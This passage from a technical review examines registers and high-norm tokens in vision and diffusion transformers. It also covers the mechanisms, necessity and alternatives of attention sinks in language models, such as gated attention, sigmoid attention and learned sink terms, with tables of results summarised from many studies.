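Diffusion transformers are a useful test of this idea. They generate pictures by removing noise step by step, and their training loss covers every patch, so the model can't discard any patch's content. Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, found no high-norm patches in the models they trained. They expected registers to be useless in these models, but registers often helped. The table gives FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

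| What the model generates | Smaller model, without → with registers | Larger model, without → with registers |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7.39 → 5.30 | 3.52 → 2.69 |
| A compressed code for the picture | 10.40 → 9.40 | 2.53 → 2.38 |
| DINOv2 features, later decoded into a picture | 6.58 → 7.48 | 3.91 → 4.44 |

Long vectors appeared in the registers when these were added, although the same models had developed none without registers. Starodubcev and colleagues infer that long vectors are useful to these networks but that the loss leaves no patch free to hold one. This account fits some large published models less well. In FLUX and PixArt-α, which generate pictures from text, a few image patches develop long vectors in the middle layers, but these return to normal length by the later layers, where the patches have to produce the output.

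In the diffusion models, different registers held the long vectors and the global information. Probes on the registers with the longest vectors identified the category about 2% of the time, while the best of the others reached about 90%, so a long vector is not a reliable sign of stored content. The benefit of registers also depended on the layer where they joined. After 120 rounds of training, a twelve-layer model scored 6.45 with 32 registers that joined after the first four layers, 11.9 with the same registers present throughout, and 11.1 with none.

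Designers had already put something like registers into diffusion models without intending to. One recent design, JiT, adds several copies of the category label to the sequence to specify what to draw. Starodubcev and colleagues replaced these copies with plain registers that carry no category information. In the smaller pixel model, the label tokens improved FID from 7.39 to 4.71, and the plain registers alone improved it to 5.30. More than three quarters of the gain therefore came from having extra tokens, so training had partly repurposed the label tokens as registers.

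The training loss can't fully explain high-norm patches. The original DINO is trained to produce a summary and has no such patches, while DINOv2 has them even though part of its loss trains it to predict the content of hidden patches. Shi and colleagues regard high norms as a late symptom of lazy aggregation, the spread of information about the object into background patches. DINO fits that view, because its background patches resemble the summary more often than its other patches do, though their vectors have normal length. But lazy aggregation is present from the start of training and in small models, so something else must determine when and where the vectors become long.

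### Do registers and high-norm patches encode the same things?

The probes suggest that registers take over storing the global information held in high-norm patches. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They trained one on the registers of a small DINOv2 model and another on the highest-norm patches of the version without registers, both at layer 8. A vision-language model then described the image patches that activated each feature most. Register features mostly matched objects and other high-level concepts, while features from the high-norm patches matched background and texture.

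Varma and colleagues also removed the five most active features from each kind of token and measured how much the network's patch vectors changed. The patch vectors' cosine similarity to the originals dropped by 48.17% when the features were removed from registers and by 0.31% when they were removed from high-norm patches.

We can learn little from these results about the patches that Darcet and colleagues discovered, because the small DINOv2 model doesn't have them. Varma and colleagues took the longest 2.37% of the vectors, which in this model come from ordinary patches. So it isn't surprising that they encode background texture, or that disturbing them does little harm.

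The large effect for registers is not evidence that their high-level features matter either, because removing the five least active features did almost as much damage (47.05%). A likely reason is that the autoencoders describe each vector with only six active features, so removing any five would come close to erasing the register. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado showed that erasing a register is harmful even when its content is not needed. Varma and colleagues themselves conclude that the damage does not depend mainly on the meaning of the removed features. Running the same comparison on the giant DINOv2 model, which does have high-norm patches, would be more informative.

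### Does the content matter more in larger models?

Two studies of registers agree on the model sizes they both cover, although their findings seem to conflict because each also covers other sizes. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado gave models the registers of other images and saw almost no loss. Lappe and Giese found that registers dominate the classification token's last-layer attention output in the largest DINOv2 model.

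| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and DINOv3, small and base | Replace registers with those of other images | Scores stay within about one point |
| DINOv2, small and base | Let the last layer's token attend only to patches | Attention output nearly unchanged |
| OpenCLIP, base | Replace high-norm patches with a constant | Accuracy unchanged |
| DINOv2, large | Let the last layer's token attend only to patches | Classification poor |
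| DINOv2, giant | Compare attention to registers only with attention to patches only | Registers alone closer to the full output |

Model size alone may therefore explain the different results, with the content of registers becoming important somewhere above 86 million parameters. But the tests also differed, because the studies of smaller models replaced the registers with something plausible, while Lappe and Giese cut them off. Cutting them off also removes anything they add equally to every image, as well as the effect of the varying share of attention they receive.

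Training can make the content of registers matter. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model that processes several images at once and uses registers to exchange global information between them. The model keeps its registers at the end because they are useful for later tasks. DINOv2's training never rewards its registers for being readable, so this result doesn't show what registers do in the giant model.

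An experiment on all four sizes of DINOv2 could distinguish between the two explanations. The experimenter would run each model normally up to the last layer, then replace the registers' value vectors with those from an image of another category, keeping the attention weights fixed. If the classification token's attention output in the giant model hardly changed, the registers would be contributing nearly the same vectors to every image, and Lappe and Giese's result would be explained by how the registers' share of attention varies between images. If the output moved towards that of the other image, the registers would be supplying information about the image, and model size would explain why the studies differ.

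Accuracy alone would not be enough to judge the outcome, because the skip connection could preserve a summary that was nearly complete before the last layer. The experimenter should therefore measure the attention output before the skip connection adds the earlier vector, and repeat the replacement at every layer to test whether the summary depended on the registers' content in earlier layers.

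## Why do language models send so much attention to the first token?

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Models usually learn to put this leftover attention on the first token. That token gets nearly the same key in every text, and its value vector is so short that attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Such attention sinks may also keep tokens from mixing too much in deep models, but the evidence for that is weaker.

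### The separator in BERT

The idea of a no-op comes from work on BERT, where the main sink was the separator [SEP]. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran the model on 1,000 pieces of Wikipedia, most of them 128 tokens long. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. [SEP] occurs only twice in each input, so evenly spread attention would have given it about 1/64 of the total.

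Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to [SEP] when their job does not apply. In one head of layer 8, for example, the object of a verb attends to that verb, and the head picks the right word 86.8% of the time. Words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. If [SEP] instead collected a summary of its passage for other tokens to read, it should attend broadly to the passage, but it gave over 90% of its attention to itself and the other separator.

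Their other evidence is that, from layer 5 on, small changes to the weight on [SEP] hardly affect BERT's word predictions. This is not independent of the short transformed values that Kobayashi and colleagues found, because the effect of a small change in $a_{ij}$ is proportional to the vector $W_O v_j$.

### How a sink lets a head do nothing

Suppose a head compares a query with a sink and four other tokens. The sink's score is 6 and the others score 0, after the division by $\sqrt{d}$. The sink's weight is then

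$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 4e^0} = \frac{403.4}{407.4} \approx 0.99.$$

If the sink's value vector has length 0.01 and the others have length 1, the weighted sum has length at most 0.02. Without the sink, each of the four tokens would get a weight of 0.25, and the sum could be fifty times as long.

The head can still respond when one of the four tokens matches the query.

| Score of the matching token | Weight on the match (%) | Weight on the sink (%) |
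|---|---|---|
| 0 (no match) | 0.2 | 99.0 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 87.5 |
| 6 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| 8 | 88.0 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 1.8 |

The sink's score works as a threshold that a matching token's score has to exceed. The threshold must rise with the length of the text, because the small weights on thousands of other tokens add up. To keep 99% of the weight against 4,000 tokens with scores of 0, the sink would need a score of about 12.9.

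Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head that behaves this way in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. Among the tokens in their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest, so the head writes a lot when it attends to the apostrophe and very little when it attends to the start marker.

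### How the first token becomes a constant

The process starts with the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself, so each head passes on that token's value unchanged. Later tokens receive averages of several values, and the differences between those values partly cancel. The first token's attention output therefore tends to lie unusually far from the average output.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested whether this makes the token a sink in Llama 2 7B. When they blocked a token ten places after the first from attending to anything before it, that token also became a sink. Multiplying the difference between the token's attention output and the average also made it a sink, but multiplying the output itself by the same factor did not.

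*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports two results that fit this account. In models that limit each token's attention to a window of recent tokens, the first token of the text was still a sink for tokens close enough to attend to it, but the earliest token in a later window usually was not. Being the earliest visible token is not enough to make a token a sink. Gu and colleagues also gave Llama 3 8B a text of one token repeated over and over. Averaging identical values gives the same value back, so every token ended up with the same vector as the first, and attention spread over all of them. The sink rate, which is the share of heads in which the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average, fell from 99% to zero.

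#### From an unusual vector to a huge one

The feed-forward part of an early layer then amplifies the difference. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced this step in Llama 2 7B, where it happens in the second layer. For a few coordinates of the output, the feed-forward part computes approximately

$$\lambda\,(s \cdot x)^2,$$

where $x$ is the token's normalised vector, $s$ is a direction that these coordinates share, and $\lambda$ is very large. The square means that doubling the component of $x$ along $s$ quadruples the output. At the first position, attention always applies the same fixed matrix, which moves nearly any token towards $s$. When Sun and colleagues put each of the 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary first, 99.65% of them developed huge values in these coordinates. The same tokens rarely did so elsewhere in a text.

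Researchers call these values massive activations. They remain in the residual stream through most of the network, until a late layer adds similar values with the opposite sign. In image models, the high norms of some patches also come from a few feed-forward neurons.

#### From a huge vector to a fixed key

Before the next attention step, normalisation divides each vector by the typical size of its numbers. If two different first tokens have the vectors (3, 1000, −2) and (−4, 1000, 5), normalisation turns them into roughly (0.005, 1.732, −0.003) and (−0.007, 1.732, 0.009). The massive activation, here 1000, makes the two normalised vectors almost identical, so their keys and values are almost identical too.

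In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's residual vector was much longer than average but that its keys and values were shorter than average. The short values explain why such a long vector can have a small effect on an attention head's output. The first token's attention scores are high because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries. In effect, the key is a learned constant that raises the first token's score in every text.

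Attention heads need enough dimensions to separate the first token's key from the others. When Sun and colleagues trained models with seven billion parameters from scratch, the sink rate rose from 4.1% with 8 dimensions per key to 46.0% with 128.

#### Are massive activations necessary?

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes sinks to massive activations, which make the first token's representation point in nearly the same direction in every text, and argues that softmax is not the cause. The sequence above supports part of this, but massive activations are only one way to make a sink. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with an extra normalisation after each attention and feed-forward part, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the sink rate hardly changed (46.0% to 44.7%). When they instead replaced the usual normalisation, the largest activation was 153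 and the sink rate was 61.0%.

Sinks can also form before the massive activation appears. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) studied 50 prompts in the language model Qwen3. Sinks formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40. The abrupt massive activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups, too late to have caused the sinks in the first 10 prompts.

### A complete circuit in GPT-2

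GPT-2 produces its sink in another way. It adds a learned position vector to each token, and its queries include a learned constant $b$, the query bias. A query is therefore $q_i = W_Q x_i + b$, and its score with a key splits into two parts:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)\cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j.$$

The second part is the same whichever token is attending, so a large $b \cdot k_1$ raises every token's attention score for the first token.

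*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains where the large value comes from in the 124-million-parameter version. The first layer's feed-forward part turns the first position vector into a signal with extreme values in three coordinates. In later layers, the key matrices map those coordinates to a direction close to $b$. The team tested each step on 300 pieces of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. The table gives the average attention from tokens in the second half of the text to the first token, in layers 4 to 11.

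| Change to the network | Attention to the first token (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3 |
| Query biases set to zero | 25.1 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 1.7 |
| Processed position signals of the first two tokens swapped | 3.5 |
| Same swap with the unprocessed position directions | 55.7 |
| All feed-forward parts skipped | 28.3 |
| Key weights for the three extreme coordinates set to zero | 36.7 |
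| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 56.3 |
| First token's word vector set to zero | 56.1 |

Skipping every feed-forward part is a crude test because it damages much else in the network. The swaps are better evidence because they exchange the directions of the two position signals without changing their size, and only the swap of processed signals removes the sink. Setting the query biases to zero leaves almost half of the attention in place, so something else must contribute.

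Replacing the first token's position vector in GPT-2 nearly eliminated the sink, even though the token still attended only to itself. Being cut off from other tokens, which produces the sink in Llama, is therefore not enough in GPT-2, where the network relies on the position vector to recognise the first token.

Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other models have sinks without query biases, without feed-forward parts or without any position signal. Training evidently produces sinks in different ways. Sinks are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one component, which suggests that they do something useful.

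### What happens when weights need not sum to one

Xiao and colleagues had proposed that sinks take the attention a head doesn't need elsewhere, because softmax makes its attention weights sum to one. Gu and colleagues tested this by training small language models, with about 60 million parameters excluding the word vectors, on five billion tokens. In the standard model, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. They did not appear when the team reduced the training data far enough while keeping the number of steps the same. So the mask and softmax alone don't produce a sink, and the network has to learn it.

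The position of the sink also depends on training. When Gu and colleagues put random tokens in the first two positions of each training example, the sink mostly moved to the second token. When they put one fixed token in the second or third position, the sink moved there.

They then changed the attention mechanism. One version gave each head an extra key whose value is zero, so the head can attend to it without adding anything to its output. Others replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each score separately to a number between 0 and 1.

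| Attention | Sink rate, first token (%) | Sink rate, extra key (%) | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2 | – | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra constant added to the output | 17.5 | – | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra key and a value of zero | 0.0 | 73.3 | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid | 0.4 | – | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, rescaled to sum to one | 30.2 | – | 3.74 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the softmax explanation. Both models use the same function for the scores, and the sink returns when the weights have to sum to one. The result held in a billion-parameter model, where sigmoid attention reduced the sink rate from 45.1% to 2.5%, although the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

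The extra-key experiment shows that heads need somewhere to put attention, and that a key whose value is zero is enough. When Gu and colleagues replaced the zero with a fixed vector of large norm, the sink moved back to the first token. The no-op account predicts this, because attending to the extra key would then have added a large vector to the residual stream.

### Do sinks keep tokens from mixing too much?

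Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also help by limiting how much attention mixes tokens together. This mixing makes tokens more alike, because attention replaces part of each token's vector with an average over others. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares the effect to stirring paints of different colours until only one colour is left.

A toy model shows why depth matters. Suppose each layer moves every token's vector a fraction $m$ of the way towards the average of all tokens:

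$$x_i \leftarrow (1-m)\,x_i + m\,\bar{x}.$$

The average stays the same, and each layer multiplies each token's distance from it by $1-m$. With $m = 0.1$, 3.4% of the distance remains after 32 layers and 0.02% after 80. With $m = 0.01$, 45% remains after 80 layers. Real networks have feed-forward parts and skip connections that help keep tokens distinct, but a deep network may still benefit from heads that mostly do nothing.

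For transformers, Barbero and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can alter token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

Each path runs from token $i$ to token $j$ through one token per layer, and its term is the product of the attention weights along it. $\bar a$ is the sum of the weights over the heads, plus a term for the skip connection, and $C$ limits how much a layer can amplify a change. When most attention goes to the first token, the weights on other paths are small, and so are their products. The derivation leaves out how a change to a token also changes the attention weights, so the formula is more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting the size of the effect.

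#### The Gemma test

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and comparing the vectors at every token and layer before and after. The change had a limited effect on other tokens when the start marker was present, but it spread much further when the marker was removed. Removing the marker also made the attention maps smoother.

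This fits the theory, but removing the marker also harms the model in other ways. In one of the paper's small models, which always had the marker at the front during training, removing it reduced the sink rate from 90.8% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model this impaired may react more strongly to a changed word for many reasons. A fairer comparison would use two models that work equally well, one trained with softmax and one with unnormalised sigmoid weights. If changes spread no further in the model without sinks, sinks would not be necessary for limiting mixing.

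### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that softmax attention cannot do some tasks accurately without a sink. The task in the proof resembles the job of the apostrophe head. Each sequence starts with a marker that has no content. Every later token contains random numbers, and one of these tokens is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after the marker, up to and including the trigger, and at every other position it must output zero.

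The theorem for one layer concerns sequences of at least four tokens whose vectors have at least five coordinates. The random numbers must come from a continuous distribution with bounded density. Choose any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. There is then an error level $\eta > 0$ such that, for every softmax model whose worst error is at most $\eta$,

$$a_{i1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{at every non-trigger position } i,$$

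with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ over the inputs. In other words, a model that is accurate enough must put almost all its attention on the marker whenever it has nothing to report.

The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the model often puts a noticeable weight on an ordinary token when it should output zero.
2. The values of such tokens must then be close to zero, or the output would be wrong.
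3. This has to hold for many different contents, including pairs of tokens that differ clearly in one number.
4. At the trigger, the model has to include the same tokens in its average. Their values are nearly zero, so it can't tell the two contents apart and must get at least one answer wrong.

Ran-Milo constructs a model that solves the task perfectly without attending to the marker, using attention that replaces negative scores with zero and does not make the weights sum to one. In experiments with 16-token sequences, trained softmax models developed strong sinks, but models with this other kind of attention did not. The proof also extends to other kinds of attention if the weights always add up to at least some minimum and adding a token never increases the weight on an existing one. This agrees with the results of Gu and colleagues, who found sinks when they rescaled sigmoid weights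 to sum to one.

The theorem is weaker for models with several layers. It guarantees only that, with high probability, at least one layer has a sink for at least one non-trigger position. It also assumes a plain stack of attention layers, without the feed-forward parts and skip connections of a language model. In a real network, a later layer could cancel unwanted output from a head, so the head would not have to write exactly zero. The theorem gives a good reason why softmax models have some sinks, but it doesn't explain why most heads in some models have them.

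### Where the explanations predict different things

Removing the requirement that attention weights sum to one can't distinguish between the two main explanations. Under either explanation, a head that can give every token a small weight doesn't need a sink, because it has no leftover attention to dispose of and can limit mixing by keeping its weights small.

| Test | If sinks hold leftover attention | If sinks limit mixing | Result |
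|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 16 tokens, with a task that needs a no-op | Strong sink | No need for a sink | Strong sink |
| Longer texts in training | No clear prediction | More sinks | More in small models, no steady rise in a large one |
| Training only on predictions late in long texts | No clear prediction | Many sinks | Few sinks |
| Larger models | More sinks if heads are idle more often | More sinks | More in two families, no clear trend in others |

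Results on whether longer training texts produce more attention sinks seem to conflict. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks when the texts were 128 tokens long. Sinks became more common with longer texts, then levelled off. Sun and colleagues used far larger models and found sink rates of 42.1%, 46.3% and 46.0% with maximum lengths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. Both results could be right if the effect levels off at shorter lengths in large models.

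The third test is harder to reconcile with the mixing account. Sun and colleagues trained a model only on its predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096, where mixing should be a greater danger than in short texts. The sink rate fell to 13.0%, and the model predicted text as well as before. When they used positions 2,048 to 6,144 instead, it fell to 5.8%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough for the prediction. This explanation is closer to the leftover-attention account. The first model's massive activations were also ten times as large as usual, so massive activations don't guarantee sinks either.

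Comparisons across model sizes give the mixing account some support. Barbero and colleagues found that the share of heads giving the first token more than 80% of their attention was 46% in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. But the largest version has almost sixteen times as many heads as the smallest, and more specialised heads may be needed less often. Of the five model families that Gu and colleagues compared, only Pythia tended to have more sinks in larger models.

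Softmax may not be the only cause of attention sinks. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that the first token also dominates in Mamba, a language model design that carries a running state through the text instead of using softmax attention. The first token's share rises with depth and is largest in the final layers. Mamba has no attention weights in the usual sense, so the paper measures an equivalent quantity, and the first token may dominate there for a different reason. The finding doesn't undermine the sigmoid experiments, which changed the sum-to-one rule directly in transformers.

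## Do attention sinks carry information, and can models do without them?

In a causal language model, the first token can't carry information about the rest of the prompt, however much attention it receives. Some sinks at later positions, in image patches and in bidirectional models do carry information about other tokens. Models can work well without a first-token sink if their attention heads have another way to add nothing.

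### What a first token can hold

The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so each layer computes its new vector from its old one alone:

$$x_1^{(l)} = F_l\big(x_1^{(l-1)}\big).$$

Here $x_1^{(l)}$ is the first token's vector after layer $l$, and $F_l$ is the same function for every text. The vector at any depth therefore depends only on the first token and its position. If every prompt opens with the same start marker, the vector is constant, so neither a probe nor a later token can get any information about the prompt from it. Without a start marker, the vector can encode the first word of the text but nothing after it.

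Later tokens can still give this constant different amounts of attention, as with the fixed key and value that replaced OpenCLIP's high-norm patches. If the first token's value vector is not close to zero, the sink acts as a bias, adding the same direction to each later token's output in varying amounts. Su and colleagues describe a similar bias, shared across every token's output, from the value vectors of sinks in models that process video, audio and text together.

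The limit is strict only for the first token. A full stop that becomes a sink halfway through a text could hold a summary of everything before it, and in a bidirectional model any token could hold a summary of the whole input.

### Dropping the first tokens from memory

A causal model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Keeping only the most recent ones saves memory on long texts. Xiao and colleagues tried this in 2023 with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, always keeping 1,024 tokens in memory. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model chooses between, so lower is better.

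| Tokens in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The 1,024 most recent | 5158.07 |
| The first four and the 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first four, and the 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Removing the first tokens shifts the heads' spare attention to other tokens, so heads that were adding almost nothing start to add irrelevant values. With 2,048 tokens in memory, dropping the first four tokens raised perplexity from 14.99 to 460.29 in MPT-7B but only from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon-7B.

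The experiment shows that the model needs tokens in those positions, but not that it needs information from them. The model worked nearly as well when four line breaks replaced the original words. The first four tokens of a book also can't hold anything about the rest of it, so they can't have supplied the context the model needed thousands of tokens later, and this report classes them as placeholders.

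Xiao and colleagues then trained small models with 160 million parameters, one of which had the same learned token at the start of every training text. That model reached a perplexity of 18.01 when it kept the learned token and the 1,023 most recent tokens, while an ordinary model had to keep two initial tokens to reach 18.05. Removing the initial tokens raised the ordinary model's perplexity to 27.87, but removing the learned token raised the first model's to 1,235, so training had made the first model depend heavily on a token that is the same in every text.

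### Writing the prompt into the first token

A sink that every later token attends to would be a convenient place to store a summary of the prompt. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) does this without retraining the model. While the model reads the prompt, the method removes the causal mask for the first token at one chosen layer, so that this token can attend to the whole prompt, including any image. The normal mask still applies to all other tokens and in all other layers.

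They tested whether the first token's vector then identified its prompt among 500 candidates, where random guessing would succeed 0.2% of the time. At the best layer, the vector identified about 68% of prompts in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, two models that answer questions about images. In the unmodified models, the vector hardly varied between prompts, as the mask requires.

The change also raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 4.7 points over the same step-by-step prompting alone, across four models given images and two given only text. Zhu and colleagues used a tenth of the questions to choose the layer separately for each model and test, and scored the models on the rest.

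These results show that a sink can be made to carry content, but they are weak evidence about what sinks normally do. They also don't fully establish that the models used the content, because the change weakened the sink as well. Attention to the first token fell by 2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B, and moved to the prompt. This is expected if a sink depends on having nearly the same key in every text, since the summary changes the key. The better answers could come from the summary, from the extra attention to the prompt, or from both. Llama improved the most even though its attention hardly moved, which favours the summary as the explanation, but Zhu and colleagues say that their measurements don't separate the two effects.

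An experimenter could test whether the model uses the summary's content by giving the first token a summary of some other prompt. If accuracy fell, the model would be using the content. If it stayed high, the weaker sink would explain the gain. Another result conflicts with this gain. Zhu and colleagues note that OutRo, an earlier method, also lifts the mask for sinks, but its developers found only marginal gains from this step alone on questions about video and sound.

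### Sinks that are free to hold something

Diffusion language models fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, so their sinks could summarise the whole text. Su and colleagues report that these sinks move around during generation and that removing them does only minor damage. One remedy for the instability is to add a token that attends only to itself but that all others can attend to. This deliberately imposes the limit that the first token has in a left-to-right model, and the added token still works as a sink.

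In diffusion models for images, sinks hold information about the whole picture, but removing them hardly affects image quality in some architectures. In one experiment that Su and colleagues review, suppressing the sinks left the match between picture and prompt unchanged but altered the picture's appearance about six times as much as masking random tokens did. Suppression removes the token's content and its place in the attention pattern, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

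The same question arises when engineers speed up image models by discarding patches partway through the network. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* tests how predictions change when a model keeps only about a tenth of its 441 patches, in randomly placed blocks. DINOv3 has a classification token and four registers, which pruning normally spares. SigLIP 2 has no such tokens, so its sinks form on patches that pruning can discard. The table shows how often the predicted category stayed the same after pruning halfway through the network.

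| Model | Tokens spared from pruning | Prediction unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Classification token and registers | 49.4 |
| DINOv3 | None | 3.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | None | 8.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Five random patches | 11.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | The five patches with the longest vectors | 36.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | An empty extra token | 8.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | An extra token given the activity that creates long vectors | 30.9 |

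The classifier for the DINOv3 rows used only the average of the patches, so removing the other tokens didn't take away its input. The SigLIP 2 controls show that the spared token has to be a sink, since sparing a few more patches or adding a blank token isn't enough.

The paper attributes the losses to missing the global context that sinks hold, but the experiment doesn't show whether the sinks' content matters or only their presence. Removing sinks from a pruned network removes both the information they store and the place where heads put spare attention. For DINOv3, presence seems the more likely explanation, because replacing its registers with an average or with registers from other images did almost no harm in models of the same size. But that test kept all the patches. After pruning, the sinks may hold the only remaining trace of the discarded patches, so their content could matter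 more. Giving the pruned model sinks from another image would settle the question.

### Giving each head a gate

If sinks exist because heads need a way to add nothing, a direct way of doing so should make them unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate after the weighted sum of values:

$$h_i = W_O\Big(g_i \odot \sum_j a_{ij} v_j\Big), \qquad g_i = \text{sigmoid}(W_g x_i).$$

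Here $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication, and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. Each number in the gate $g_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token that is attending. When the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to.

They trained language models on 400 billion tokens. The models have 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

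| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7 | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.8 |
| One value per number in the output | 0.12 | 4.8 | 94 | 5.761 | 60.8 |
| One value per head | 0.17 | 7.3 | 98 | 5.792 | 60.1 |
| Same values for all heads | 0.27 | 30.1 | 286 | 5.801 | 60.1 |
| On the values, before the weighted sum | 0.22 | 29.7 | 125 | 5.820 | 59.2 |
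| Same values for every input | 0.34 | 36.4 | 471 | 5.917 | 59.0 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.65 | 45.1 | 892 | 5.900 | 60.1 |

A large sink remains in the variants where an individual head can't switch off at an individual token. A gate on the values, for instance, depends on the token being read, not the one attending. A gate that can't go below 0.5 can't switch anything off, and the sink stays almost as strong as before. Similarly, when Gu and colleagues made all the heads in a layer share the extra keys and values, the sink moved back to the first token.

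Removing the sink can't account for all of the improvement in quality, because the restricted gate left the sink in place and still achieved nearly half of the best gate's reduction in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part to the gate's non-linearity. Without a gate, a head multiplies the values by two learned matrices in succession, which is no more expressive than using a single matrix. Putting a gate between the two matrices makes the combination more expressive. Extra parameters alone don't explain the gain, since a model with twice as many added parameters and no gate only reached a perplexity of 5.964.

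A smaller pair of models, with 1.7 billion parameters, gives some idea of how sinks affect performance on long texts. After training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the gated and ordinary models scored 79.8 and 79.5 at that length on RULER, a test of long-context skills, so sinks seem to have done little harm within the trained length. Qiu and colleagues then stretched the models' position signals to cover 128,000 tokens without further training. At the new length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. The researchers suggest that the sink pattern can't adapt when the position signals change, but offer no rigorous explanation.

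### A learned sink term

Some released models use a simpler device. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight language models in which each head has a learned number $b$ in the denominator of the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_m e^{s_{im}}}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the usual attention score. The term works like the extra key with a value of zero that Gu and colleagues tested, except that its score doesn't depend on which token is attending. The head still has a sink, but the sink is no longer a token and can't carry information.

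Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) adopts the same term for a model with 309 billion parameters. Most of its layers let each token attend only to the latest 128 tokens, so later tokens in a longer text can't use its start as a sink in those layers. In tests on a 32-billion-parameter model, switching most layers to this short window lowered MMLU from 57.3 to 54.9, and adding the sink term raised it to 58.3. Xiaomi didn't test the term in a model whose layers all attend to the whole text, so the result shows only that the term helps where the ordinary sink is unavailable.

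The term doesn't fully replace the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that the smaller gpt-oss model still has first-token sinks, particularly in its middle layers. It proposes that heads sometimes need to add a constant vector, which the start token can provide but a term without a value can't. If so, some sinks supply a bias rather than just letting a head add nothing, though that bias still carries no information about the prompt.

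### How the designs compare

In *Softpick*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) trained several designs under the same conditions, each with 340 million parameters and a short run of 10,000 steps. They counted sinks using the same 30% threshold as Gu and colleagues.

| Attention | Heads with a sink (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9 | 271 |
| Exact zeros allowed, but weights still sum to one | 25.6 | 312 |
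| Softmax with a fixed 1 added to the denominator | 16.4 | 84 |
| Softmax with a learned sink term | 8.8 | 107 |
| Gated | 2.0 | 49 |
| Softpick | 0.0 | 59 |

Softpick, the paper's replacement for softmax, gives a weight of exactly zero to any token with a negative score but still counts that token in the denominator, so the weights can sum to less than one. The second row shows that allowing exact zeros doesn't remove sinks if the weights must still sum to one.

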